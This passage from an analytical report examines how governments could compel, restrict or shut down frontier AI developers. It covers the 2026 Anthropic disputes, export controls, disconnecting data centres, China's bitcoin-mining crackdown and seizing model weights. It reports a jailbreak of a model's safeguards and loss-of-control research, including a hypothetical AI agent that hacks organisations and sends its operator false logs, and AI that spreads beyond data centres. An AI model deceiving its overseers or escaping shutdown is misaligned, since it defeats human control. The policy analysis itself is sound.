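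The Act also lets the president make a company accept contracts it doesn't want, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. It has rarely used the power otherwise, so nobody knows how broadly a court would let the government apply it.

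Hegseth was probably demanding Claude without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this was the same product, with the same weights and abilities, sold on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of its service and that it sells nobody an unrestricted Claude. Under the Act's regulations, a company may normally refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks that neither side has a decisive argument, but that the breadth of the allocation power favours the government.

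A demand to retrain Claude to remove certain safeguards from the model itself would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The government would have an argument, since the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, judges expect Congress to clearly authorize any vast new power that officials claim, and the court recently used that doctrine against Trump's emergency tariffs. There is also an unsettled free-speech argument. If a company's training choices express its values, forcing it to change them may force it to express values it rejects.

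Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case a magistrate judge refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Pentagon would be relying on a stronger statute than the FBI did, but a court might still be unwilling to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

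The Act can therefore certainly give the Pentagon priority over other customers for a model that Anthropic already sells, but this is where a government needs the Act least. It is least certain to cover the work of continuing to improve a model under new direction.

A company that received a formal order would probably comply under protest, because disobeying is a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Rozenshtein also points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. The threat didn't change it, even though other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work and Anthropic was isolated.

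### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth applied the supply-chain label under two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases, both on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court within weeks, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

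Lin also found that the statute covers the risk of an adversary sabotaging a military system, and that it lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier only from certain sensitive systems. It does not let the Pentagon stop contractors from doing business with that supplier. The Justice Department had partly conceded this when it told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

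The appeals court in Washington, which heard the other case, was much more deferential to the government. In April it refused to suspend the label, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's need to manage its AI supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining an operation.

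On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own sensitive systems, but did not let it make the rest of the government or its contractors avoid the company.

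The Pentagon did not get Claude on the terms it had asked for. Anthropic could hold out partly because most of its customers are outside the military. It told the court that the measures, if they took effect, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. That is a heavy loss, but a company valued at a trillion dollars can survive it. A developer that earned most of its money from the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

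### The order of 12 June

The June dispute was about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public with safeguards against misuse for hacking. It limited Mythos, which lacks some of those safeguards, to a smaller group of users.

Soon after the launch, a company told officials it had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its compute (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

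At 5.21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody. They were down worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

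The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made the model work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that holding every developer to this standard would stop the release of new frontier models.

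Both parties had an interest in their own version of events. Anthropic wanted its product back, and officials had to justify an extraordinary step against a company they were already fighting in court. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, which makes its account somewhat less convincing. But Anthropic itself thought that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so officials had reason to worry about the next jailbreak.

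### Whether using a model counts as an export

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, with immediate effect, and has often done so to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no precedent for a letter that covered every foreigner in the world.

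Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a 2018 statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence. That rule applies to named countries, including China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for denying Canadian civilians access to a chatbot.

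It is even less clear that using a model counts as an export. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule would fit well if Anthropic gave a foreign engineer the model's weights. But ordinary users never receive the weights. They send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back.

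The department's own past statements favour Anthropic. Between 2009 and 2014 it issued three advisory opinions concluding that remote use of software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 rule, a release must reveal the technology itself, so potential access isn't enough. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

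The department can reply that access to a model gradually gives away the technology, because a foreign company can put huge numbers of questions to it and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and others of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the department's argument unconvincing, because the rules already exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary programs, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the original code.

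Anthropic never put these arguments to a court. It called the order a misunderstanding, obeyed it and negotiated. The only lawsuit Mayer Brown mentions came from a customer with employees in Canada. Breaking export controls can mean up to 20 years in prison, so a company has good reason to obey an order before challenging it, even if it expects to win. The government also produced the order quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

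### How access came back

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. The group had more than 100 members, all American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was available to the public again the next day, 19 days after the letter.

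Around the same time, Anthropic promised to give the government future frontier models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way of scoring how serious a jailbreak is. Fable also came back with extra safeguards that pass some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. These concessions are fairly modest, since American officials had already helped to test Fable's safeguards before its launch and part of Anthropic's promise was to continue that work.

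OpenAI's experience that month may better show how much a state can get without force. DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to a competitor that declined a request, complied without an order.

### Why the order worked and the ultimatum failed

In June the government wanted Anthropic to stop doing something. The company could comply by itself in an evening, and officials could check by trying to log in. In February the government wanted Anthropic to keep cooperating as a supplier on terms it disliked. Hegseth could punish the company for refusing, but that wouldn't give him an unrestricted Claude.

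The June order stopped only two of Anthropic's models. The company's data centres went on running its other models, and the government gained no machines and no copy of the weights. The order denied foreigners the use of Fable but did nothing to find or secure copies of the model. Federal agencies that used the two models also lost access until the exemption of 26 June.

The Pentagon had bought Claude Gov for use on its own systems, so Anthropic couldn't switch that version of Claude off. This ordinary purchase gave the government more lasting control over a working model than either confrontation did. But it covered only the versions already delivered, and Anthropic would still have to train the next one.

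Supporters of the territorial view can fairly cite the June episode as evidence, because a letter was enough and nobody had to visit a data centre. The R Street Institute argues that export controls need a physical chokepoint, which software usually lacks. But a model that runs only on its developer's servers has one, and the developer can close it with a few commands.

That also limits what the episode can prove. Anthropic controlled the switch and used it without anyone physically forcing its engineers to. The company says it supports a government power to block unsafe models, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A firm determined to escape the state's control would leave its models running and wait to see what officials did. The events of 2026 did not test whether a government could control such a firm.

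### Whether a president could take the machines

If a company ignored an order, an American president would need a legal basis for taking its data centre. The second title of the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, once provided one by letting the president requisition property needed for national defence. Congress let that title lapse in 1953 but kept the powers over priorities and allocation. Hegseth could therefore have used the Act to put Anthropic under orders, as he threatened, but not to take anyone's servers.

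The leading case on taking property without such a power also comes from the Korean War. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The takeover was much like the one Seth Herd imagines for AI companies. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay in their jobs and run the mills for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

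The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president's power to give such an order must come from an act of Congress or the constitution, and found it in neither. Two statutes did allow seizures, but the government admitted that it hadn't met their conditions. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes, and had decided against it. The majority also held that Truman's role as commander-in-chief didn't let him take over factories at home to keep production going. The mills went back to their owners, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

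The ruling would be a serious obstacle to a president who sent troops to Abilene on his own authority. Oracle, which owns the chips there, could make much the same argument as the steel companies. The obstacle would be smaller if the president could cite a statute. The Selective Service Act, one of the two seizure laws that existed in 1952, is still in force. It lets the president take over and run a company's plant, with fair compensation, if the company refuses an order for goods that the armed forces need. But the law covers "articles or materials", and a court might not accept that an AI model's answers are either.

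The allocation power in the Defense Production Act may be more useful because it mentions facilities. A president could try to allocate Abilene's capacity to a government project while leaving Oracle to own and operate the chips. That would come close to a requisition without the government taking physical control. The government would argue that it had the congressional approval Truman lacked. Oracle would argue that Congress had deliberately let the requisition power lapse and that officials were reviving it under another name. Oracle seems to have the better argument if the government took all of the site's capacity for years, but a weaker one if it took part of that capacity for a few weeks during a war.

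The 1952 ruling gives an AI company much less protection when the president tells the government to stop buying its products than when he tries to take its property. Anthropic relied on the ruling in San Francisco, arguing that no law let the president order every agency to stop using its products. Anthropic won on other grounds, but Lin rejected this claim because the company hadn't shown that the president clearly lacked the authority to give his own agencies that order.

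A court ruling could also come too late. A trial judge ruled against Truman after three weeks, but the government appealed and kept the mills for almost eight weeks in total. That did the owners little lasting harm, because a steel mill is much the same when it is returned. A court could return Anthropic's servers just as easily, but by then officials might have copied any weights they could read. The judge could order them to delete the copies, but Anthropic would have to trust that they had done so. A temporary order on the first day would therefore protect an AI developer better than a final victory two months later.

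### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle much of this by giving officials clear powers. Days before the June letter, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block a frontier model if outside testing finds unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks that if Washington is to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a defined process.

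In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the bill that comes closest to addressing seizure. It would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The department would also have to draw up options, including nationalisation, for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Members of Congress have since proposed other bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

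None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department a firmer basis for another letter like the one in June. Only the House had passed it when Mayer Brown described it as pending at the end of June. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would only have officials study nationalisation, and a president who wanted to carry it out would have to ask Congress for the power.

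## Whether cutting power and closing sites stops the computing

Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026 when it received the Commerce Department's letter. If a developer ignored such an order, officials would have to stop the machines themselves. Cutting grid power is the obvious first step, but many sites would keep computing for a day or more without it.

### How a utility disconnects a data centre

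A large data centre takes its power from the high-voltage network through its own substation. The utility can usually cut that supply in seconds by opening circuit breakers from a control room. A crew can then lock the switches so that nobody on the site can restore the supply.

The computers usually keep running when grid power is cut. Batteries take over at once and last a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Operators commonly store enough diesel for one or two days and arrange deliveries for longer outages. When a power line failed outside Washington, data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup power in about 30 seconds. That was twice the size of a similar event in 2024, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent events in which backup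 power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

A large diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre of fuel per kilowatt-hour. Huawei's campus at Horinger has 170 MW of IT power in use, so with cooling it probably draws between 200 and 255 MW. Running all of that on diesel would take 50,000 to 64,000 litres an hour, or about two road tankers. If police blocked the access road, the generators would stop once the fuel stored on site ran out.

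Some AI sites have no backup power, so a utility could stop them in seconds. *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) describes a data centre with neither batteries nor generators. It relies on the local grid to work 99.99 per cent of the time, which allows for less than an hour of outages a year. Going without backup makes most sense for training, because the operator regularly saves the weights during a run and can restart from the last saved version.

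Police can also take control of the building, and electricians can then shut down the generators and the racks of chips within hours, however much diesel is left. Cutting the fibre lines instead would immediately end the service for users, but a training run inside the building could continue, because its chips mostly exchange data with one another.

### Sites with their own power plants

Vincent (2026) reports in *Power First* that developers increasingly generate their own electricity on site as a permanent supply, not just as backup. At one campus in Utah, Caterpillar is installing 4 gigawatts of gas generators, more than the city of Austin uses, according to *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026). Ordering the local utility to cut power would do little to stop a site like that.

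But the gas arrives through a pipeline, and very few sites can store much of it. If the pipeline company closes a valve, the generators soon stop unless they can switch to diesel. So the state still has a supplier it can give orders to, but that supplier is now the pipeline company.

How the state could cut the power also depends on who owns the power plant. The same article describes three gas-fired plants that the utility Entergy is building in Louisiana for a single Meta data centre. Because Entergy will own them, the state could order it to stop generating. If the developer or its landlord owned the plants, the state would have to deal with the gas supplier or send people into the plants.

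Nuclear power would be harder to cut off from outside. A typical reactor runs for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, so a blockade would take far too long to work. A planned complex in Texas would have four new reactors as well as three gas plants. But a reactor needs a licence and a large trained staff, and the government could order the operators to shut it down. The developer would then have to keep control of the plant against the state, which is much harder than storing diesel.

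### What Texas law allows

Texas, where OpenAI's Abilene campus is located, was one of the first American states to pass a law on disconnecting very large electricity users. Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. It mainly covers customers that draw 75 MW or more, though COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas guide, notes that the state regulator may lower that threshold.

The compulsory part applies during "firm load shed", when the grid operator cuts customers off because there isn't enough electricity for everyone. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* explains that this part covers non-critical customers that take power at transmission voltage and connected after 31 December 2025. OpenAI was already using part of the Abilene campus by then, so the campus's original connection probably falls outside the rule.

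The law also has a voluntary programme that, according to Utility Dive, pays large users to cut demand or switch to backup generation when a utility asks. It requires what the law firm Pillsbury calls a "kill switch" for data centres built beside an existing power plant, controlled by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which runs most of the state's grid. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that the operator can disconnect large users remotely when the grid is under extreme stress.

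These powers exist to prevent blackouts, so an official who used them against a disobedient developer when electricity was plentiful would be acting outside the law's purpose. They also may not stop any computing. A House committee's version of the bill, the Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 6*, let the grid operator require a large customer to either start its backup generators or use less power, so a data centre could have complied by starting its generators and keeping all its chips running.

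Federal emergency orders have worked in a similar way. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents could run their air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October, another order allowed large customers to be moved to backup power if necessary (Combs 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). The officials wanted to free up electricity, and it suited everyone for the computing to continue.

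### Who controls the switch in China

The Chinese government owns the grids. State Grid, which belongs to the central government, supplies most of the country, and China Southern Power Grid supplies five southern provinces. Inner Mongolia Power, which belongs to the regional government, supplies western Inner Mongolia, including the area around Horinger and Ulanqab. Beijing would therefore probably go through regional officials to disconnect Huawei's campus, and those officials have their own reasons to want data centres.

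That is still a much shorter route than in the United States. State companies run the grid, so there is no private utility worried about being sued for breaking a contract, and the grid companies' managers owe their careers to the party. State companies also run the main telecom networks, so Beijing can have a site's electricity and internet connection cut without asking a private company for help.

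### The 2021 campaign against Bitcoin mining

China has already tried to stop one kind of computing, bitcoin mining, across the country. Miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins. In September 2019, China had about three-quarters of the hashrate, which is the total speed of guessing.

Inner Mongolia, which had missed its energy-saving targets, was the first to act. In early 2021 it announced that all cryptocurrency mining there would stop by the end of April. On 21 May the Financial Stability and Development Committee, which answered to China's cabinet, called for a national crackdown on mining and trading. Inner Mongolia then proposed penalties for data centres and power plants that helped miners. On 9 June, Qinghai province and a major mining district in Xinjiang ordered mines to shut. On 18 June,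 Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within two days. In September, the national planning agency and ten other bodies banned new mining projects and told local governments to phase out the rest.

The timing of the Sichuan order mattered because many miners moved their machines there each summer to use cheap hydropower. Rauchs (2021) found in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 per cent at the start of the 2020 wet season to 61.1 per cent at its peak. By mid-June 2021, officials had closed the Sichuan sites as well as the coal-powered ones in the north.

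Rauchs (2021) points out in *Geographic shift* that the world's hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June, roughly China's whole share just before the crackdown. It reached its lowest point on 27 June, a week after Sichuan's deadline and 37 days after the committee's announcement. The authorities didn't have to find every machine, because many of the biggest mines were at sites they already knew about and depended on power companies that took orders from the state.

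### How much mining came back

Rauchs and colleagues at Cambridge estimated each country's share of the world's Bitcoin hashrate, the computing power used for mining. They used the internet addresses of miners in four large pools, groups that combine their machines and divide the winnings. At one point these pools covered only about 37 per cent of the world's hashrate. The next update, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), showed a sudden recovery in China's share. More recent figures come from Hashrate Index, a mining company's data service, in its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and Philpot's update of the same title (2026).

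| Date | China's share of world hashrate (per cent) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5 | Rauchs |
| April 2021 | 46 | Rauchs |
| July–August 2021 | About 0 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| October 2025 | 14.1 | Hashrate Index |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2 | Philpot |

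The figure of zero for China's share is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have found or built enough hidden sites to go from nothing to 22 per cent within a month. They think many Chinese miners kept working secretly, using foreign proxy servers to disguise their location, and later grew confident enough to use Chinese ones. The fall in the world's hashrate was real, though, because machines behind a proxy still count towards the total. The most likely explanation is that most Chinese miners did switch off in June, and that some restarted secretly within weeks while others shipped their machines abroad.

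China's falling share since then also understates how much mining goes on there, because the worldwide total has grown. Philpot puts Chinese mining in mid-2026 at about 115 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses), twice the worldwide total on 27 June 2021. Newer machines are far more efficient, so China may not have twice as many as the world had then, but its mining industry is still active. Another data company, CryptoQuant, put China's share higher in late 2025, at 15 to 20 per cent, according to Cryptonewz (2025).

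Bitcoin miners returned to China because mining there was profitable. *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, attributes the rebound mainly to cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in energy-rich provinces. Provinces with surplus power have less reason to check who buys it.

Chinese police are still closing bitcoin mines. ForkLog reports that analysts linked a fall in China's hashrate in early 2026, from 125 to 120 exahashes per second, to raids in Xinjiang the previous December. But low bitcoin prices were pushing miners out of business everywhere. In the latest quarter the hashrate fell by about 8 per cent in the United States, which has no ban, and by only 4 per cent in China. It's hard to tell how much of the Chinese decline the raids caused.

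### Why an AI cluster is harder to hide

A mining machine is about the size of a shoebox and draws roughly three kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. It works on its own and needs little data, so it can run anywhere with cheap power and a basic internet connection. The Cambridge researchers found that covert miners mostly relied on small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. If the police found one site, the machines at the others would keep mining.

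Training a frontier model is very different, because its thousands of chips constantly exchange results and normally have to sit close together. Losing part of the cluster can interrupt the whole run. The site also needs heavy cooling and enough power for any utility to notice. Hiding a training run on the scale of Horinger would mean hiding as much electricity use as a small city's. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres. Methods for training one model across many distant sites could eventually reduce this difference.

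Inference is much closer to mining. Barnett says a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. A server with eight AI chips draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as three mining machines, and text answers need very little bandwidth. A developer with a finished model could probably hide a few hundred running copies about as well as a miner hides machines. It couldn't hide a service with millions of customers, because the service would need far more chips and its customers would have to know where to connect.

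A state could therefore stop the training of new frontier models and any large public AI service much more completely than China stopped Bitcoin mining. It would have more trouble stopping a small group from using a model that already exists.

### How quickly a government could act nationwide

Research on shutting down AI across a country is mostly about systems that have escaped human control. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could quickly and lawfully stop such a system by cutting its electricity. They place disconnection from the grid last of six escalating steps, after measures such as shutting down the model, closing the data centre and cutting its network connections. A power cut is the least precise and most costly step.

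The report's main example is an AI agent that a mid-sized firm runs on rented machines and uses for hacking. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations and sends the firm false logs, so nobody there notices. The company that made the underlying model has no control over the agent or the machines. Officials could try to have the site's internet connection cut, but they would have to reach many private companies, and a single missed route could leave the agent online. According to the report, the realistic way to force a shutdown would probably be through the courts.

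A disobedient developer would be easier to stop than this agent in some ways. It has managers whom the police can arrest, and often a landlord or cloud company that would not want to get into trouble with it. Colgan and colleagues also accept that legal obstacles might quickly be set aside in an emergency that threatened civilisation. They are pessimistic mainly about serious but less extreme cases, in which a utility's lawyers would still have time to ask what authority the government had.

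Congress is considering the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill unveiled in July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The companies would have to build the technical means to do it. That would help with developers that obey the law, but if a developer disobeyed, the government would still need some way to stop its machines from outside. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus more on who should decide than on how to carry out the decision.

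A 2025 paper from the American research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, concentrates on preparing governments and developers for such incidents. Another RAND paper, by Vermeer, examines three last resorts that might work against an AI that had spread around the world: a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI to hunt it down. All three have serious limits, and they would be far too destructive to use against a company whose location is known.

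For that easier case, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a shutdown as technically fairly straightforward, as long as the AI is confined to data centres. If the AI has spread to personal computers, the paper says a shutdown may not be possible at all.

China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining gives a rough idea of how quickly a state could shut sites down. Mining reached its lowest point a little over five weeks after the national announcement, but the provincial orders worked within days. The Chinese government would have far fewer large AI sites to close, and it already knows where they are. With orders prepared in advance, it could probably disconnect them from the grid within a day and shut down nearly all of them within three, as backup generators ran out of fuel or police got inside. The US government could physically do the same, but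 a court might intervene before the generators ran out of diesel.

Disconnecting every site at once would be risky, because a grid has to match supply to demand continuously and suddenly losing several gigawatts of demand disturbs that balance. After the data centres near Washington switched to backup, the grid took 11 minutes to settle and lights flickered as far away as Chicago. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) argues from this event that reliability rules need updating. Grid operators would want to disconnect sites in stages, which would be safer but would give the developer some warning.

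### What else would stop

Horinger probably serves various customers, so cutting power to the whole campus to stop one developer would also stop the other customers' computing. The developer's own customers would lose its models everywhere, including hospitals and government offices that had nothing to do with the dispute. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that AI agents already manage complex tasks in emergency response, transport, telecommunications, banking and health care. Some of those systems could switch to another supplier within minutes if only one developer went down, but not if the state closed every large AI site in the country.

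The damage would be worse if officials tried to stop small hidden clusters by cutting power to whole districts. Iran gives a rough idea of what that would involve, although nobody there was trying to stop the mining. After American and Israeli strikes on its military and energy infrastructure in February 2026, the country's hashrate fell from about 9 to 2 exahashes per second, according to Philpot, and it has stayed near that level. That is a proportionally much larger fall than Chinese police have achieved in recent years, but it came from damage to a grid that homes and hospitals also depend on. In Kazakhstan, a week-long internet outage in January 2022 forced miners to suspend work, but it also cut off everyone else who needed to be online.

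A government that wanted to stop a single developer would do less harm by sending technicians to turn off particular racks than by cutting power to the site. The technicians would need the operator to tell them which ones. If the operator refused, or if the developer shared machines with other customers, officials would have to choose between a slower search and turning off the whole building.

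## Whether captured machines yield a working model

A government that wants to use a model has to be careful about cutting the power. Doing so stops the computing, but it also wipes the chips' memory, which may be the only place on the site where the weights are readable.

### From the drive to the chip

When a model isn't running, its weights are stored on drives, normally encrypted. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can restore it. A frontier model's weights take up several terabytes, while the key is usually 32 bytes long. A separate service manages the key and may be in another building or country.

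When a server starts, it proves its identity to the key service, receives the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of its AI chips. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so each chip holds a slice. Without further protection, the weights stay readable in that memory until the server restarts or loses power.

Some copies of the model weights may be outside the data centre. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still had weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become rarer. Where this still happens, police might find a readable copy more easily at the office than at the data centre.

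### Confidential computing

A developer that rents its machines has to protect its model weights from the machines' operator as well as from the police. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep data encrypted while a machine processes it, so that the operator can't read it. The server's main processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with keys that the operator's software never has. The AI chips start in a matching protected mode, and the hardware encrypts the links that carry data between them.

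Before trusting a machine with anything valuable, the developer asks it for a signed report of its hardware and loaded software, a step called attestation. The developer can hold the decryption key for its weights itself and release it only to machines that pass. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this as protecting the weights, the users' questions and the model's answers the whole time they are on the machine.

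If OpenAI used this at Abilene and it worked perfectly, the US government could take over Oracle's chips with Oracle's full help and still be unable to read the weights inside them.

But Intel and AMD don't intend their products to withstand attacks that require physical access to a machine, SecurityWeek reports. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's version of the technology, also excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chips from its threat model. Research published in 2025 found that people with physical access could defeat the latest protections from all three companies. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what the technology is supposed to guard against.

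Few attackers have better physical access than a government that has occupied the building. Confidential computing would probably slow it down, but a developer shouldn't count on more than that until chipmakers have better defences against physical attacks. The 2025 research covered American hardware, so it doesn't show how well Huawei's chips at Horinger would resist such attacks. A developer there would also have less reason to trust attestation, which relies on the manufacturer's signature, because Beijing has far more influence over Huawei than over Nvidia.

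### If the staff cooperate

Encryption hardly matters if staff cooperate. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve any request for access to its weights, so a state might need to coerce two employees instead of one, but two would probably be enough. Copying two terabytes over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection takes less than half an hour. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its most sensitive systems, to make theft slow and easy to notice, but the people who set that limit can also lift it.

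The staff can also hand over the code and passwords and explain how everything works. The government then has the weights and a running model on the first day, much as in Seth Herd's story of armed men walking into the office. The developer may still have copies elsewhere.

### If the staff refuse and the machines are running

At first the model keeps answering its customers. Officials can stop the service or use it as a customer would, but they don't yet have a file they can move to other machines. The weights are inside the chips, and extracting them without the staff's help would take specialists, who might fail. Using an employee's open session wouldn't help for long at Anthropic, where the accounts with the most powerful cloud access require a new login every hour.

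Officials would also have to decide whether to leave the internet connection on. If they leave it on, the developer's staff elsewhere may be able to log in and shut the machines down. If they cut it, the machines may lose contact with the key service, and any server that restarts will stay locked. Servers in a large cluster fail every day, so the captured service would gradually shrink, and the government couldn't copy the model to other machines.

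### If the machines are off and the keys are gone

In this case the government has drives full of scrambled data. No computer could try every possible 32-byte key.

A state could also read the drives by exploiting a flaw in the encryption itself, and recent news makes that seem less remote. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the first week of December 2026 the US government disclosed that AI developers had made discoveries that threaten encryption now in use. The details are secret. Eight technology companies responded by urging everyone to move to post-quantum standards, which replace the methods for exchanging keys and signing messages. Stored files usually rely on a different kind of cipher, so the locked drives are probably still safe, though a key once sent over a network may be less so.

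If the keys are abroad, the government can put pressure on anyone at home who can retrieve them. Suppose DeepSeek kept its keys in Singapore but its managers in Hangzhou could retrieve them with a password. Beijing could then get the keys by pressuring those managers. The arrangement protects the weights only if the people in Singapore can refuse to release the keys, but DeepSeek would then need their cooperation every time it restarted its servers. If the keys no longer exist, putting pressure on people won't recover them.

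Even if a raid on Horinger recovered no weights, the government would still have all the chips there in working order. It could wipe the drives and run a different model on the chips, such as one the developer has already published.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels, which are the usual way to describe how well a developer protects its weights. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and some insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the developer a top priority.

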